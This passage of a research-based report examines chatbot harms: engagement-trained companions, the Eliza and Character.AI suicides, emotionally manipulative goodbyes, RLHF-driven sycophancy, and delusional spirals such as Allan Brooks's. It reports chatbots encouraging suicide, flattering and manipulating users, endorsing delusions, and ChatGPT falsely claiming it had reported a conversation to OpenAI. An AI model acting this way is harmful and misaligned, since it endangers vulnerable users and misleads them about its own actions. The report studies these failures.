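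Because the assignment was random and the groups were large, this is strong evidence that the choice of replies changes how long people talk and whether they return. Irvine and colleagues did not measure mood, sleep or loneliness, so it is not evidence of harm. They assumed that people who find replies captivating will talk for longer. This is often true, but the reward model is trained on the same label whether a user is staying up all night writing about death or enjoying a detective story.

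The company also had a financial reason to want longer conversations. When the Belgian newspaper *De Standaard* (2023) tried the app, Chai allowed 70 free messages a day and repeatedly offered a subscription at €14 a month. Irvine and colleagues do not say which users received which version, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the reward model selected the replies that Pierre read.

### Replies to a user who says goodbye

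De Freitas and colleagues studied what happens when a user tries to leave a chatbot conversation. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. The share of conversations containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2% across three sets, and it rose with the length of the conversation.

They then tested six companion apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user and exchanged four messages with a companion, and then the researchers sent a goodbye from a fixed list. Two of the researchers read each reply and judged whether it used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint at something the user would miss. They found it in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. These five averaged 37.4%. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none, which brings the average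 for all six to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though its researchers had published a method for maximising engagement. So training for engagement does not necessarily produce clingy goodbyes, though Chai may have changed its system in the two years between the studies. De Freitas and colleagues picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so some of the replies may be due more to the character's persona than to the company's training. They leave open whether such replies come from training, prompts or a side effect the designers did not notice.

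To test whether the tactics work, they ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each participant talked for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion named Jessie and then said goodbye. The software answered with one of six randomly assigned replies, and the participant could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds stayed |
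|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| Plea not to leave, because the companion exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |
| Remark that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Complaint that the user has not answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 |
| Hint that the companion has one more thing to tell | 3.60 | 98 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one did. De Freitas and colleagues report up to 14 times more engagement, but even the most effective reply added only about three messages and less than a minute and a half. The extra messages were associated with curiosity and anger, not with enjoyment or guilt. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had kept writing. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and many participants were just being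 polite.

In another experiment, with 1,160 adults, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. In a third, 1,137 adults each read one of the replies and said how they would react. The plea and the grabbed arm made them more inclined to give up the app, but the hint, which had kept people longest, did not.

These experiments did not measure distress or dependence. The participants were adults who had only just met the companion or were reading about an imaginary one. A teenager who has talked to the same character every night for months may well feel the guilt that these participants did not, but the experiments did not test this.

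### Pierre and Eliza

Pierre was in his thirties, worked as a health researcher and had two young children. The main account of his death is La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), which draws on a two-hour interview with his widow, Claire, and on chat logs she found on his computer and phone. The newspaper changed both names.

Claire said that her husband had begun to worry about the climate roughly two years earlier. He had set aside his doctorate after a disappointing publication, read everything he could find on global warming and withdrawn from his family. He also became very religious. Six weeks before his death he began to talk to Eliza, and soon he was typing at all hours. Claire compared the chatbot to a drug he could no longer do without. She had paid it little attention at first and learned what the conversations contained only after he died.

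According to La Libre, which read the logs, Eliza almost always agreed with Pierre and never contradicted him. When he worried about what would become of his wife and children, it told him they were dead. It also wrote, "I feel that you love me more than her," and promised that it and Pierre would live together in paradise. Claire said he offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would look after the planet and save humanity through artificial intelligence. The chatbot did not try to dissuade him from suicide, according to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*.

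La Libre printed what it described as the last exchange, in which the chatbot asked Pierre why he had not acted sooner and whether he still wanted to join it. Pierre also told it that he had once been suicidal after receiving what he took to be a sign from it, a Bible verse. These passages are much more serious than a missing helpline number, because the chatbot treated his death as a way for them to be together. But the newspaper chose the passages, and the full logs and the persona's instructions are not public. Vice found several user-made characters named Eliza on the app as well as the default one, all with different personalities.

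Some early reports named the wrong model. La Libre wrote that Eliza used ChatGPT technology, and The Brussels Times said that OpenAI had developed it, before correcting its article on 29 March 2023. The model was based on GPT-J, developed by a group called EleutherAI, and Chai had trained it further. Thomas Rialan, one of Chai's founders, told Vice that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. Rialan and his co-founder William Beauchamp also co-wrote the engagement paper.

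Claire is convinced that her husband would still be alive without Eliza. La Libre reported that a psychiatrist he saw from time to time felt the same. Her view deserves weight because she had watched him live with his fears for two years, and he died only after these six weeks with the chatbot. In the logs, the chatbot also did more than passively agree with him. His plan to trade his life for the planet depended on someone who could accept the trade, and the chatbot took that role.

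Still, Pierre was unwell before he started talking to Eliza. About a year earlier, Claire had urged him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit or treat him. *De Standaard* also mentions a history of psychological difficulties. He had become isolated, turned to religion and stalled in his doctorate before he used the chatbot. Claire said he also already hoped that AI would solve the climate crisis, although *La Libre*'s closing paragraph attributes that belief to Eliza. He may have talked to the chatbot so much because he was already getting worse.

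The logs are good evidence that the chatbot encouraged a suicidal man, assuming La Libre quoted them fairly, but they don't establish whether he would have lived without it. A newspaper article reported the psychiatrist's opinion in one sentence, without a clinical history that others could examine.

### What Chai changed and what journalists found

*De Standaard* tested the app before Chai had added any warning. Its reporters created a character named Shirley and pretended to be depressed. Shirley tried to cheer them up a few times, then encouraged suicide. No alert appeared. When the newspaper sent Rialan a screenshot, he replied that the bots were meant as friends and that the company had never intended to hurt anyone. A few days later he sent a screenshot of a new warning.

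The message read, "If you have suicidal thoughts, do not hesitate to seek help," as quoted in The Markup's *In AI We (Don't) Trust*. Beauchamp told Vice that the team had worked around the clock on it from the moment they heard of the death. He said the app had 5 million users, some of whom had asked to marry their chatbot. Vice then tried the app and still obtained dangerous information about suicide when it explicitly asked for help to die.

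Both tests used scripted users, and neither newsroom reported how many attempts it made, so the tests cannot show how often the app failed. They show that a reporter could reproduce the kind of reply La Libre had described, which makes it less likely that Pierre's logs were an isolated case. Vice's test also shows that a notice placed beneath a reply does not stop the model from producing the same kind of reply as before. In June 2023 *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023) named content safeguarding as one of the platform's three safety principles.

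### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

The evidence about Sewell's conversations is more direct. Garcia, a lawyer, reset his iCloud password and used the account to reach his Character.AI profile, where she recovered some of his chats. She also found a journal in his bedroom, according to *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (2025) by Tech Justice Law, one of the two organisations that represented the family. The complaint includes screenshots and one complete conversation. According to the complaint, users can edit a chatbot's replies, and some of the saved replies are labelled "edited", so their original wording is unknown.

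According to the complaint, he first used the app on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. He chatted mostly with characters named after those in the television series *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen, whom he called Dany. The screenshots show romantic and sexual messages sent to him, and the complaint says he had mentioned his age in the chats. Tech Justice Law adds that one character urged him to stay "loyal" by avoiding other women. The complaint also alleges that the company rated the app as suitable for children aged 12 and over until about July 2024. If so, the company's choice of age rating made the romantic persona available to him.

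According to the complaint, the Daenerys character repeatedly brought up suicide after Sewell said he had thought of it. It asked whether he had a plan. When he answered that he had something in mind but was not sure about it, the chatbot replied, "That's not a reason not to go through with it." This reply comes closest to direct encouragement among the messages made public.

The last exchange is more ambiguous. Sewell promised to come home to Dany, and the chatbot asked him to come as soon as possible. When he asked what would happen if he came home right now, it replied, "Please do, my sweet king." He died soon afterwards. A person who knew he had talked about suicide earlier might have understood what he meant by "home". A language model continuing a love story would probably give the same reply whether or not the user was in danger, particularly if the talk of suicide was no longer in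 its context window. The reply was still unsafe, because the company had decided to let a model play a lover to a teenager without a reliable check for this situation.

Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a United States Senate subcommittee that her son had made other statements in the minutes before his death. She said her lawyers had read them, but she had not been allowed to because Character.AI claimed them as trade secrets.

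Sewell's journal is the best evidence of his dependence, because he wrote it at the time and for himself. In one entry he wrote that he liked staying in his room because he could detach from "this 'reality'" and feel closer to Dany, as quoted in The New York Times' *Can a Chatbot Named Daenerys Targaryen Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide*. In another he said that he could not go a day without her and that they both became depressed when apart. He also listed not being lonely among the things he was grateful for, so the app gave him something he valued even as it took up more of his life.

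Accounts differ on whether he believed Dany was real. The complaint says he lacked the maturity to understand that she was not. The *Times*, in a passage reprinted in OODA Loop's *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?*, reported that he knew he was talking to a language model. Both could be partly right, since a boy can know that a character is software and still write in his journal as though she misses him. Weizenbaum's secretary also knew what ELIZA was and still wanted privacy with it.

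Character.AI argued in court, as part of its defense, that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covers its chatbots' output. In March 2025 a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a dedicated team moderates characters "proactively and in response to user reports". The company later barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations. In January 2026 it agreed to settle the case, as Duffy reported for CNN in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. None of this establishes whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

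Garcia told the Senate that her son's death was avoidable and was caused by prolonged abuse by chatbots. The order of events gives her claim some support. She said Sewell had been diagnosed with mild Asperger's syndrome as a child but had no serious behavioural or mental health problems before he used the app. According to the complaint, he had become withdrawn and had left the school basketball team by May or June 2023. He later fell asleep in class and used his snack money to pay for a $9.99 monthly subscription. When his parents took away his phone, he looked for other devices to reach the app on.

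But many teenagers first become depressed at about this age, and one who is starting to withdraw may look for undemanding company. The date of his first use and the account of his decline come from a complaint written after his death. In November and December 2023 he had five sessions with a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI, so the diagnosis doesn't show whether the app contributed. Lack of sleep and trouble at school, both of which the complaint attributes to the app, may have made him worse.

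His last week is just as hard to interpret. On 23 February he got into trouble for talking back to a teacher, and his parents took his phone until the end of the school year. He wrote in his journal that day that he was hurting because he could not stop thinking about Dany. Separation from the chatbot was therefore a likely source of his distress, but the trouble at school and the prospect of months without a phone may also have contributed. On 28 February he found the phone and wrote to Dany. He may already have decided to die and opened the app to say goodbye, or he may have been undecided until he read the reply. The unpublished messages might help show which, but the case settled before a trial could examine them.

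## How an agreeable chatbot can strengthen a false belief

Eliza almost always agreed with Pierre, according to the newspaper that read his logs. Chai had trained its system to keep people talking, but general assistants meant to answer questions can also be too agreeable. For three weeks in May 2025, after Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lived near Toronto, asked ChatGPT about the number pi, it assured him that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Much of this agreeableness comes from training, and a user who treats agreement as evidence can become very sure of something false.

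### How training rewards agreement

In preference training, raters may have to choose between a reply that corrects a user's mistake and one that goes along with it. Many choose the correction, but others choose the agreeable reply because they share the mistake, cannot tell which reply is right, or find agreement kinder. The reward model therefore learns to give some credit for agreement, and the chatbot trained on its scores agrees more often than before, though nobody intended this.

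In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether human raters preferred replies that agreed with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a set of human comparisons that Anthropic had published and used GPT-4 to label each pair for 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these labels. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful replies. Even so, the assistants of the time easily abandoned correct answers when challenged. When the researchers responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of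 questions.

A weak preference can have a large effect because training amplifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training.) In their idealised version, training reweights the replies that the model could already have given:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

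Here x is the user's message, y is a possible reply, π₀ is the reply's probability before preference training and π is its probability afterwards. The reward model's score is r, and β is how hard the developers push towards high scores. Because the score is in an exponent, a modestly higher score can make a reply several times more likely. Suppose a model endorses a false claim in 20% of its replies and corrects it in the rest, and training triples the weight of endorsements relative to corrections. Endorsements then rise to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or 43%. The same training would make endorsements rarer if corrections scored higher, and it would not produce endorsements in a model that never made them.

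Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's false belief to each, and generated 64 replies per question that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Training with these scores therefore pushes a chatbot towards error on a large minority of the questions and towards the truth on the rest.

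Researchers at Meta found an even less consistent preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable replies were in three collections of human choices and checked whether agreement was warranted. In Anthropic's collection, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. Preferences were almost evenly split in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement involved correct claims. When users made wrong claims about morals or relationships, people favored agreeable replies by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on replies to their own messages, but favored less agreeable replies by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

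Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that people who rate replies to their own messages would favour agreement more than other raters, because they hold the mistaken beliefs those messages contain. The Chatbot Arena figure is consistent with this, although the collections differ in other ways too. Raters' preferences seem to depend a good deal on who the raters are and what the company asks them to judge.

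Companies also use language models as raters, and the written instructions those raters follow can make a chatbot more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading instructions for pleasant-sounding values without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded replies that avoid "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on 20 such sets of instructions wrongly agreed in 39.9% of tests on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked those 20 values because they expected an effect, and 20 random values gave mixed results.

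### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made two relevant changes to ChatGPT in April 2025. On 10 April it extended the memory feature, which had mostly kept short notes about the user, so that new chats could also draw on past conversations. On 24 and 25 April it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted on 2 May, OpenAI acknowledged that besides flattering users, the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

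OpenAI trains each update on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. This time it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, made changes to memory and used newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a reply felt when the user read it, but the user may learn only weeks later that the advice was bad. The rating also comes from the person who wrote the message, whose ratings Shapira and colleagues expect to be the most biased.

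The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and launched the update. The user trial was very unlikely to catch the problem, because it measured whether users liked the model and the update had made the model too inclined to please them.

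Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model whose goals were clearly different from the ones it wanted. As evidence, he cited the section against sycophancy in OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour.

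The rollback restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, which still showed some sycophancy and which OpenAI has since withdrawn too. Brooks's conversations took place in May, after the rollback, so the faulty update cannot explain them. OpenAI left the memory extension in place, writing that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### From a suggestion to a conviction

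A single flattering reply may do little harm, but agreement can reinforce itself. Suppose a user raises an idea as a question. The model affirms it and elaborates, perhaps adding a name, technical vocabulary and a few applications. Because the user did not write this new material, it can look like independent confirmation. She returns more convinced and states the idea as fact. The model's next reply continues from that statement and from its own earlier praise.

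As she grows more certain, the chatbot may agree with her even more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models about 3,300 test messages written to invite wrongful agreement. The models wrongly agreed with 34.2% of the messages in which the user seemed closed to disagreement, but with only 14.0% of those in which the user welcomed it. The study compared different messages and didn't follow users over time, but the result suggests that chatbots are less likely to correct a person who has stopped doubting.

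Memory can carry the theme into a new chat. If a stored note records that the user is developing a new theory of time, the chatbot may treat the theory as a given in the next chat. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured a related effect by placing a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user before each test message. Wrongful agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone was not the cause.

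Those profiles were synthetic. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They also found the largest increases in sycophancy with memory profiles, including a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Clinicians describe a similar cycle but pay more attention to the rest of the user's life. Olisaeloka and colleagues write that it often starts with ordinary use for work or study and shifts to personal or philosophical subjects once the chatbot has proved helpful. Loneliness and stress lengthen the sessions, lost sleep makes clear thinking harder, and the user sees less of the people who might object. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) proposes a "delusional feedback loop" of vulnerability, exposure, validation and repetition. The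 hypothesis draws on 35 sources that range from case reports to opinion articles.

### Allan Brooks

Brooks, who was 47 and had no history of mental illness, is the man in the lawsuit mentioned earlier whose ChatGPT use began with his son's schoolwork. Hill and Freedman (2025) told his story in *The New York Times*, in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens*, using the transcript and interviews with him. His eight-year-old son had asked him to watch a video about pi, and Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain more. He spent nearly 300 hours in the conversation over 21 days and came to believe that his formula could break encryption and power a levitation beam. His health, work and family life suffered, and he thought that he was under surveillance and contacted cybersecurity agencies.

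He had doubts, and asked ChatGPT more than fifty times whether the discovery was real, according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, who summarise the case for psychiatrists. "You're not just hyping me up, right," he wrote in one message. ChatGPT reassured him each time. He was checking the theory with the same system that had helped to invent it, and earlier parts of the conversation shaped its answers. Longreads (2025) paraphrases Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, as saying that chatbots can have trouble recognising when a long conversation has become absurd.

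Brooks finally described the theory to Google's Gemini, whose context window contained none of the previous three weeks of conversation. Gemini replied that the theory was very unlikely to be true, and Brooks stopped believing it.

Adler read about the case and obtained the full transcript, more than a million words long, from Brooks. His analysis, published that October, found a fabrication that earlier coverage had missed. When Brooks wanted the conversation reported, ChatGPT repeatedly told him that it had flagged it to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025), but it had no way to do so. A user who had begun to suspect the chatbot could therefore believe that people at the company already knew.

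Adler also ran a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks through classifiers that OpenAI had helped to develop and had made public before the conversations began. The classifiers labelled more than 85% of the messages as unwavering agreement with the user and more than 90% as affirming that he was special. These are automated labels from one man's chats, but they suggest that OpenAI had tools that could have detected the pattern.

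### How much an agreement is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to say what Brooks's fifty reassurances should have counted for. It tells a person how far to change a belief on new evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × P(agreement if the idea is true) / P(agreement if the idea is false)

A user might give her idea a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. If she assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one, each agreement doubles the odds. After five agreements the odds are 32 to 9, and she now gives the idea a 32/41 chance, or about 78%.

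If the chatbot agrees whether or not an idea is true, the two probabilities are equal and the fraction is 1, so the belief stays at 10% however many times it agrees. She calculated correctly from a wrong assumption about the chatbot. Most chatbots are somewhere in between. Five agreements from one that agrees with every true idea and 90% of false ones would justify raising the belief to about 16%.

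Even that calculation gives the five agreements too much weight, because it counts them as separate pieces of evidence, as if five strangers had each looked at the idea. When they come from one model in one conversation, the later ones partly repeat the first.

### A simulated user who reasons perfectly

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who applies Bayes' rule without error. She has to decide between two statements, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, and starts by giving each a 50% probability. In each round she voices one of them, more often the one she finds more likely, and the chatbot answers with a piece of evidence. An impartial reply reports a randomly chosen true finding, while a sycophantic reply gives whatever evidence, real or made up, most supports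 the view she has just voiced.

Each finding shifts the simulated user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so twelve more findings for the false statement than for the true one make her 99% sure of the false one. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often she became that sure. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it happened in half of the conversations when every reply was. If chance tips her slightly towards the false statement, she voices it more often and gets more support for it, even though the simulated chatbot is not designed to mislead her.

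This user is rational but assumes the chatbot is impartial, so the obvious remedy is to warn her. Chandra and colleagues tested a second version of the user, who fully understood how sycophantic replies work and could estimate how frequent they were. She spiralled far less. But when between 10% and 50% of the replies were sycophantic, she still spiralled more often than she did with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, she could easily detect the flattery and spiralled less often.

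Restricting the chatbot to true findings also helped, but it could still choose which ones to mention. For the warned user, this chatbot was more dangerous than one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to spot than invention.

Chandra and colleagues conclude that people should not expect to do better than an ideal reasoner. That does not quite follow, because the simulated user gets all her evidence from the chatbot, whereas a real user can ask a mathematician or read a book. The simulation describes someone who has stopped consulting other sources, as Brooks nearly had. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents another mathematical model, in which sycophantic feedback strengthens an existing belief once it passes a critical threshold, and strong enough outside evidence can reverse it. Gemini's verdict seems to have done this for Brooks.

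### Influence in both directions

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested the loop on real conversations, using 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Most of these people came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The labelling method came from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which also counted sycophantic replies.

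Mehta and colleagues then asked how well earlier messages predict the next one. For each speaker they used a model of this form:

log-odds of a delusional message = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

The starting level is α, z₁ is the influence of the other speaker's delusional messages, and z₂ is the influence of the speaker's own. Each influence jumps when a delusional message appears and then fades, and the β values set how strongly each one acts.

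| Influence | Momentary strength (β) | Turns until it halves | Average over the logs (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The model fitted the logs much worse when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from it. This suggests that the chatbots affected what users went on to write, rather than merely echoing them. A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but it faded within a turn or two, while the chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer.

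The largest average influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, at 1.09, which roughly triples the odds of another delusional message. Bing Chat probably kept returning to declarations of love for the same reason. Sycophancy is therefore only part of the explanation. A chatbot that has endorsed a delusion once may keep endorsing it to stay consistent, even when the user's latest message gives it little to agree with.

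The evidence is about timing and does not prove cause, because sleeplessness or a change of subject could make both sides' messages more delusional without one driving the other. The labels are imperfect, since even human raters agreed only moderately on which messages were delusional, and 19 people who sought help cannot represent chatbot users in general. Most of those whose model was known had used GPT-4o, but the behaviour did not end with that model. *DelusionEval* (2026) describes a test in which newer chatbots continued conversations from the transcripts of 18 people who reported such spirals, and the chatbots still produced replies of the same kind.

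### Experiments with ordinary users

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested whether agreement makes people surer of themselves. They studied disputes between people, a milder setting than delusion.

The researchers first measured how readily 11 models took the user's side. On 3,027 requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 48% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. In an example that The Decoder reprints, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. Reddit users said visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o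 called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Three experiments with 2,405 American adults followed. In the first two, participants imagined being at fault in such a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table compares people who got sycophantic replies with those who got critical ones.

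| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

On the seven-point scales, agreement in the live chat raised participants' belief that they were right by about one point and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by half a point. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. Neither a warm tone nor a label saying that the reply came from an AI changed these judgments. Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted them more, and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. Training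 a chatbot on user approval would therefore tend to favour sycophantic replies.

Because participants were randomly assigned, the experiments are good evidence that what a chatbot says about a quarrel changes how sure people feel. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from flattery. The experiments had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so criticism may have lowered certainty as much as agreement raised it. The "dependence" in the title is an intention to return, stated after one session, which is much milder than Sewell's attachment to Dany. Being too sure of having been right in a quarrel is also much milder than a delusion. The experiments support one step of the loop, in which agreement leaves an ordinary person more convinced.

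### Explanations from psychiatry, and an objection

In 2023, before most of these cases came to light, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. He argued that the conversation feels like one with a person even though the user knows it is not, and that this tension could feed delusional explanations. He also argued that users have room to speculate about how the machine works. He had no cases to report at the time, and the mechanism he proposed was not sycophancy. It could explain why someone comes to believe that a chatbot is conscious or spying on them, but it fits less well with Brooks's belief, which was about mathematics.

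Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues gave the chatbot's agreement a more central role in their explanation. They examined 17 cases that news articles had described in detail, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025). Some people believed they had a messianic mission or had found a hidden truth, some believed the AI was sentient or divine, and others believed it loved them. In several cases, practical use gradually turned into fixation.

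In *The Lancet Psychiatry* in March 2026, Morrin and colleagues called the result "epistemic drift", a "progressive weakening of confidence in shared reality or accepted knowledge structures" (quoted in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, 2026). The term suits cases in which no single reply looks decisive. Press reports of such cases tend to cover dramatic stories and seldom include a full psychiatric history. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* accepts that sycophancy matters but treats it as an incomplete explanation of what happens to these users.

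A more sceptical view is that delusions have always included the technology of the day. People with psychosis have believed that the radio was broadcasting their thoughts or that the television was sending them messages, and few psychiatrists would say that the radio made them ill. On this view, the chatbot provides the theme of the delusion, and without it the person would have become deluded about something else. Mehta and colleagues, who set out this objection, add that an encouraging reply doesn't necessarily leave a person worse off than a different reply would, since contradicting a delusion often doesn't work either.

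A radio broadcasts the same words to everyone, so the listener has to supply the personal meaning, whereas a chatbot responds to the belief itself and adds to it. Dohnány and colleagues, in *Nature Mental Health*, compare this to *folie à deux*, in which one person's delusion grows through contact with another who comes to share it. The comparison is imperfect because a language model holds no conviction of its own, but Mehta and colleagues did find user and chatbot influencing each other in the logs they analysed.

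The objection probably holds for some people, especially those who were psychotic before they used the chatbot. It is harder to apply to Brooks, who had no psychiatric history, kept asking whether his discovery was real, and gave up the belief after another chatbot told him the discovery almost certainly wasn't real. A delusion in the strict sense doesn't yield so easily to contrary evidence, which suggests that his belief had depended on ChatGPT's continued agreement.

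## What chat logs and patient reports show about people who were harmed

Brooks let outsiders read his whole transcript, but most people who say a chatbot harmed them have not made theirs public. In 2026 researchers published evidence about more of these cases: chat logs from 19 users, 185 written reports, a search of Danish psychiatric records and several case reports by doctors.

### Chat logs from 19 users

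Moore and colleagues described the logs in March 2026. The 391,562 messages belong to 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. One participant accounts for nearly a third of the messages, while five others supplied only one conversation each. Mehta and colleagues used logs from the same collection to measure how user and chatbot influence each other.

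The researchers read the logs and wrote a short account of each. In nine logs, the user had developed a pseudoscientific theory, such as a way to travel faster than light. The AI's supposed sentience was a main theme in nine, including some of the same logs. Several began with ordinary projects. One person wrote a screenplay with the chatbot, had it play a recurring character and fell in love with the character. After the chatbot explained some physics wrongly, another person came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. A third showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted its claims to be sentient. The chatbot dismissed these and told the user they were in danger because they had discovered something that others had worked hard to suppress.

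Some participants designed rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next and to check that it was still the same one. Starting a new chat could feel like losing a companion. One participant came to believe that an AI company was killing sentient beings.

The researchers wrote 28 codes for things a message might do, to count how often each occurred. The codes cover sycophancy, delusional content, the relationship between user and chatbot, the user's mental health, and harm to the user or others. A language model scored each message from 0 to 10 on every code that applied to its sender, and a code counted as present if its score reached a set level. A user's message counted as delusional if it expressed apparently sincere belief in something impossible or extremely implausible. Fiction, jokes and widely held beliefs such as astrology did not count.

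### How reliable the labels are

The researchers checked the labels on 560 messages, 20 for each code. Three people judged each message, and the model agreed with the majority of them 77.9% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this check, pₒ is 0.779 and pₑ is about 0.49, so kappa is (0.779 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.57. The human raters agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.61 on a similar measure.

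The model missed 8 of the 191 messages that most of the human reviewers had coded, and it flagged 116 that most had not. The shares reported for the logs are therefore more likely to be too high than too low. Some codes are also much less reliable than others. The percentages in the table are averages across participants, so the heaviest users do not dominate them.

| Code | Average share of that speaker's messages | Flagged messages that human raters confirmed |
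|---|---|---|
| User expresses a delusional belief | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusional belief | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
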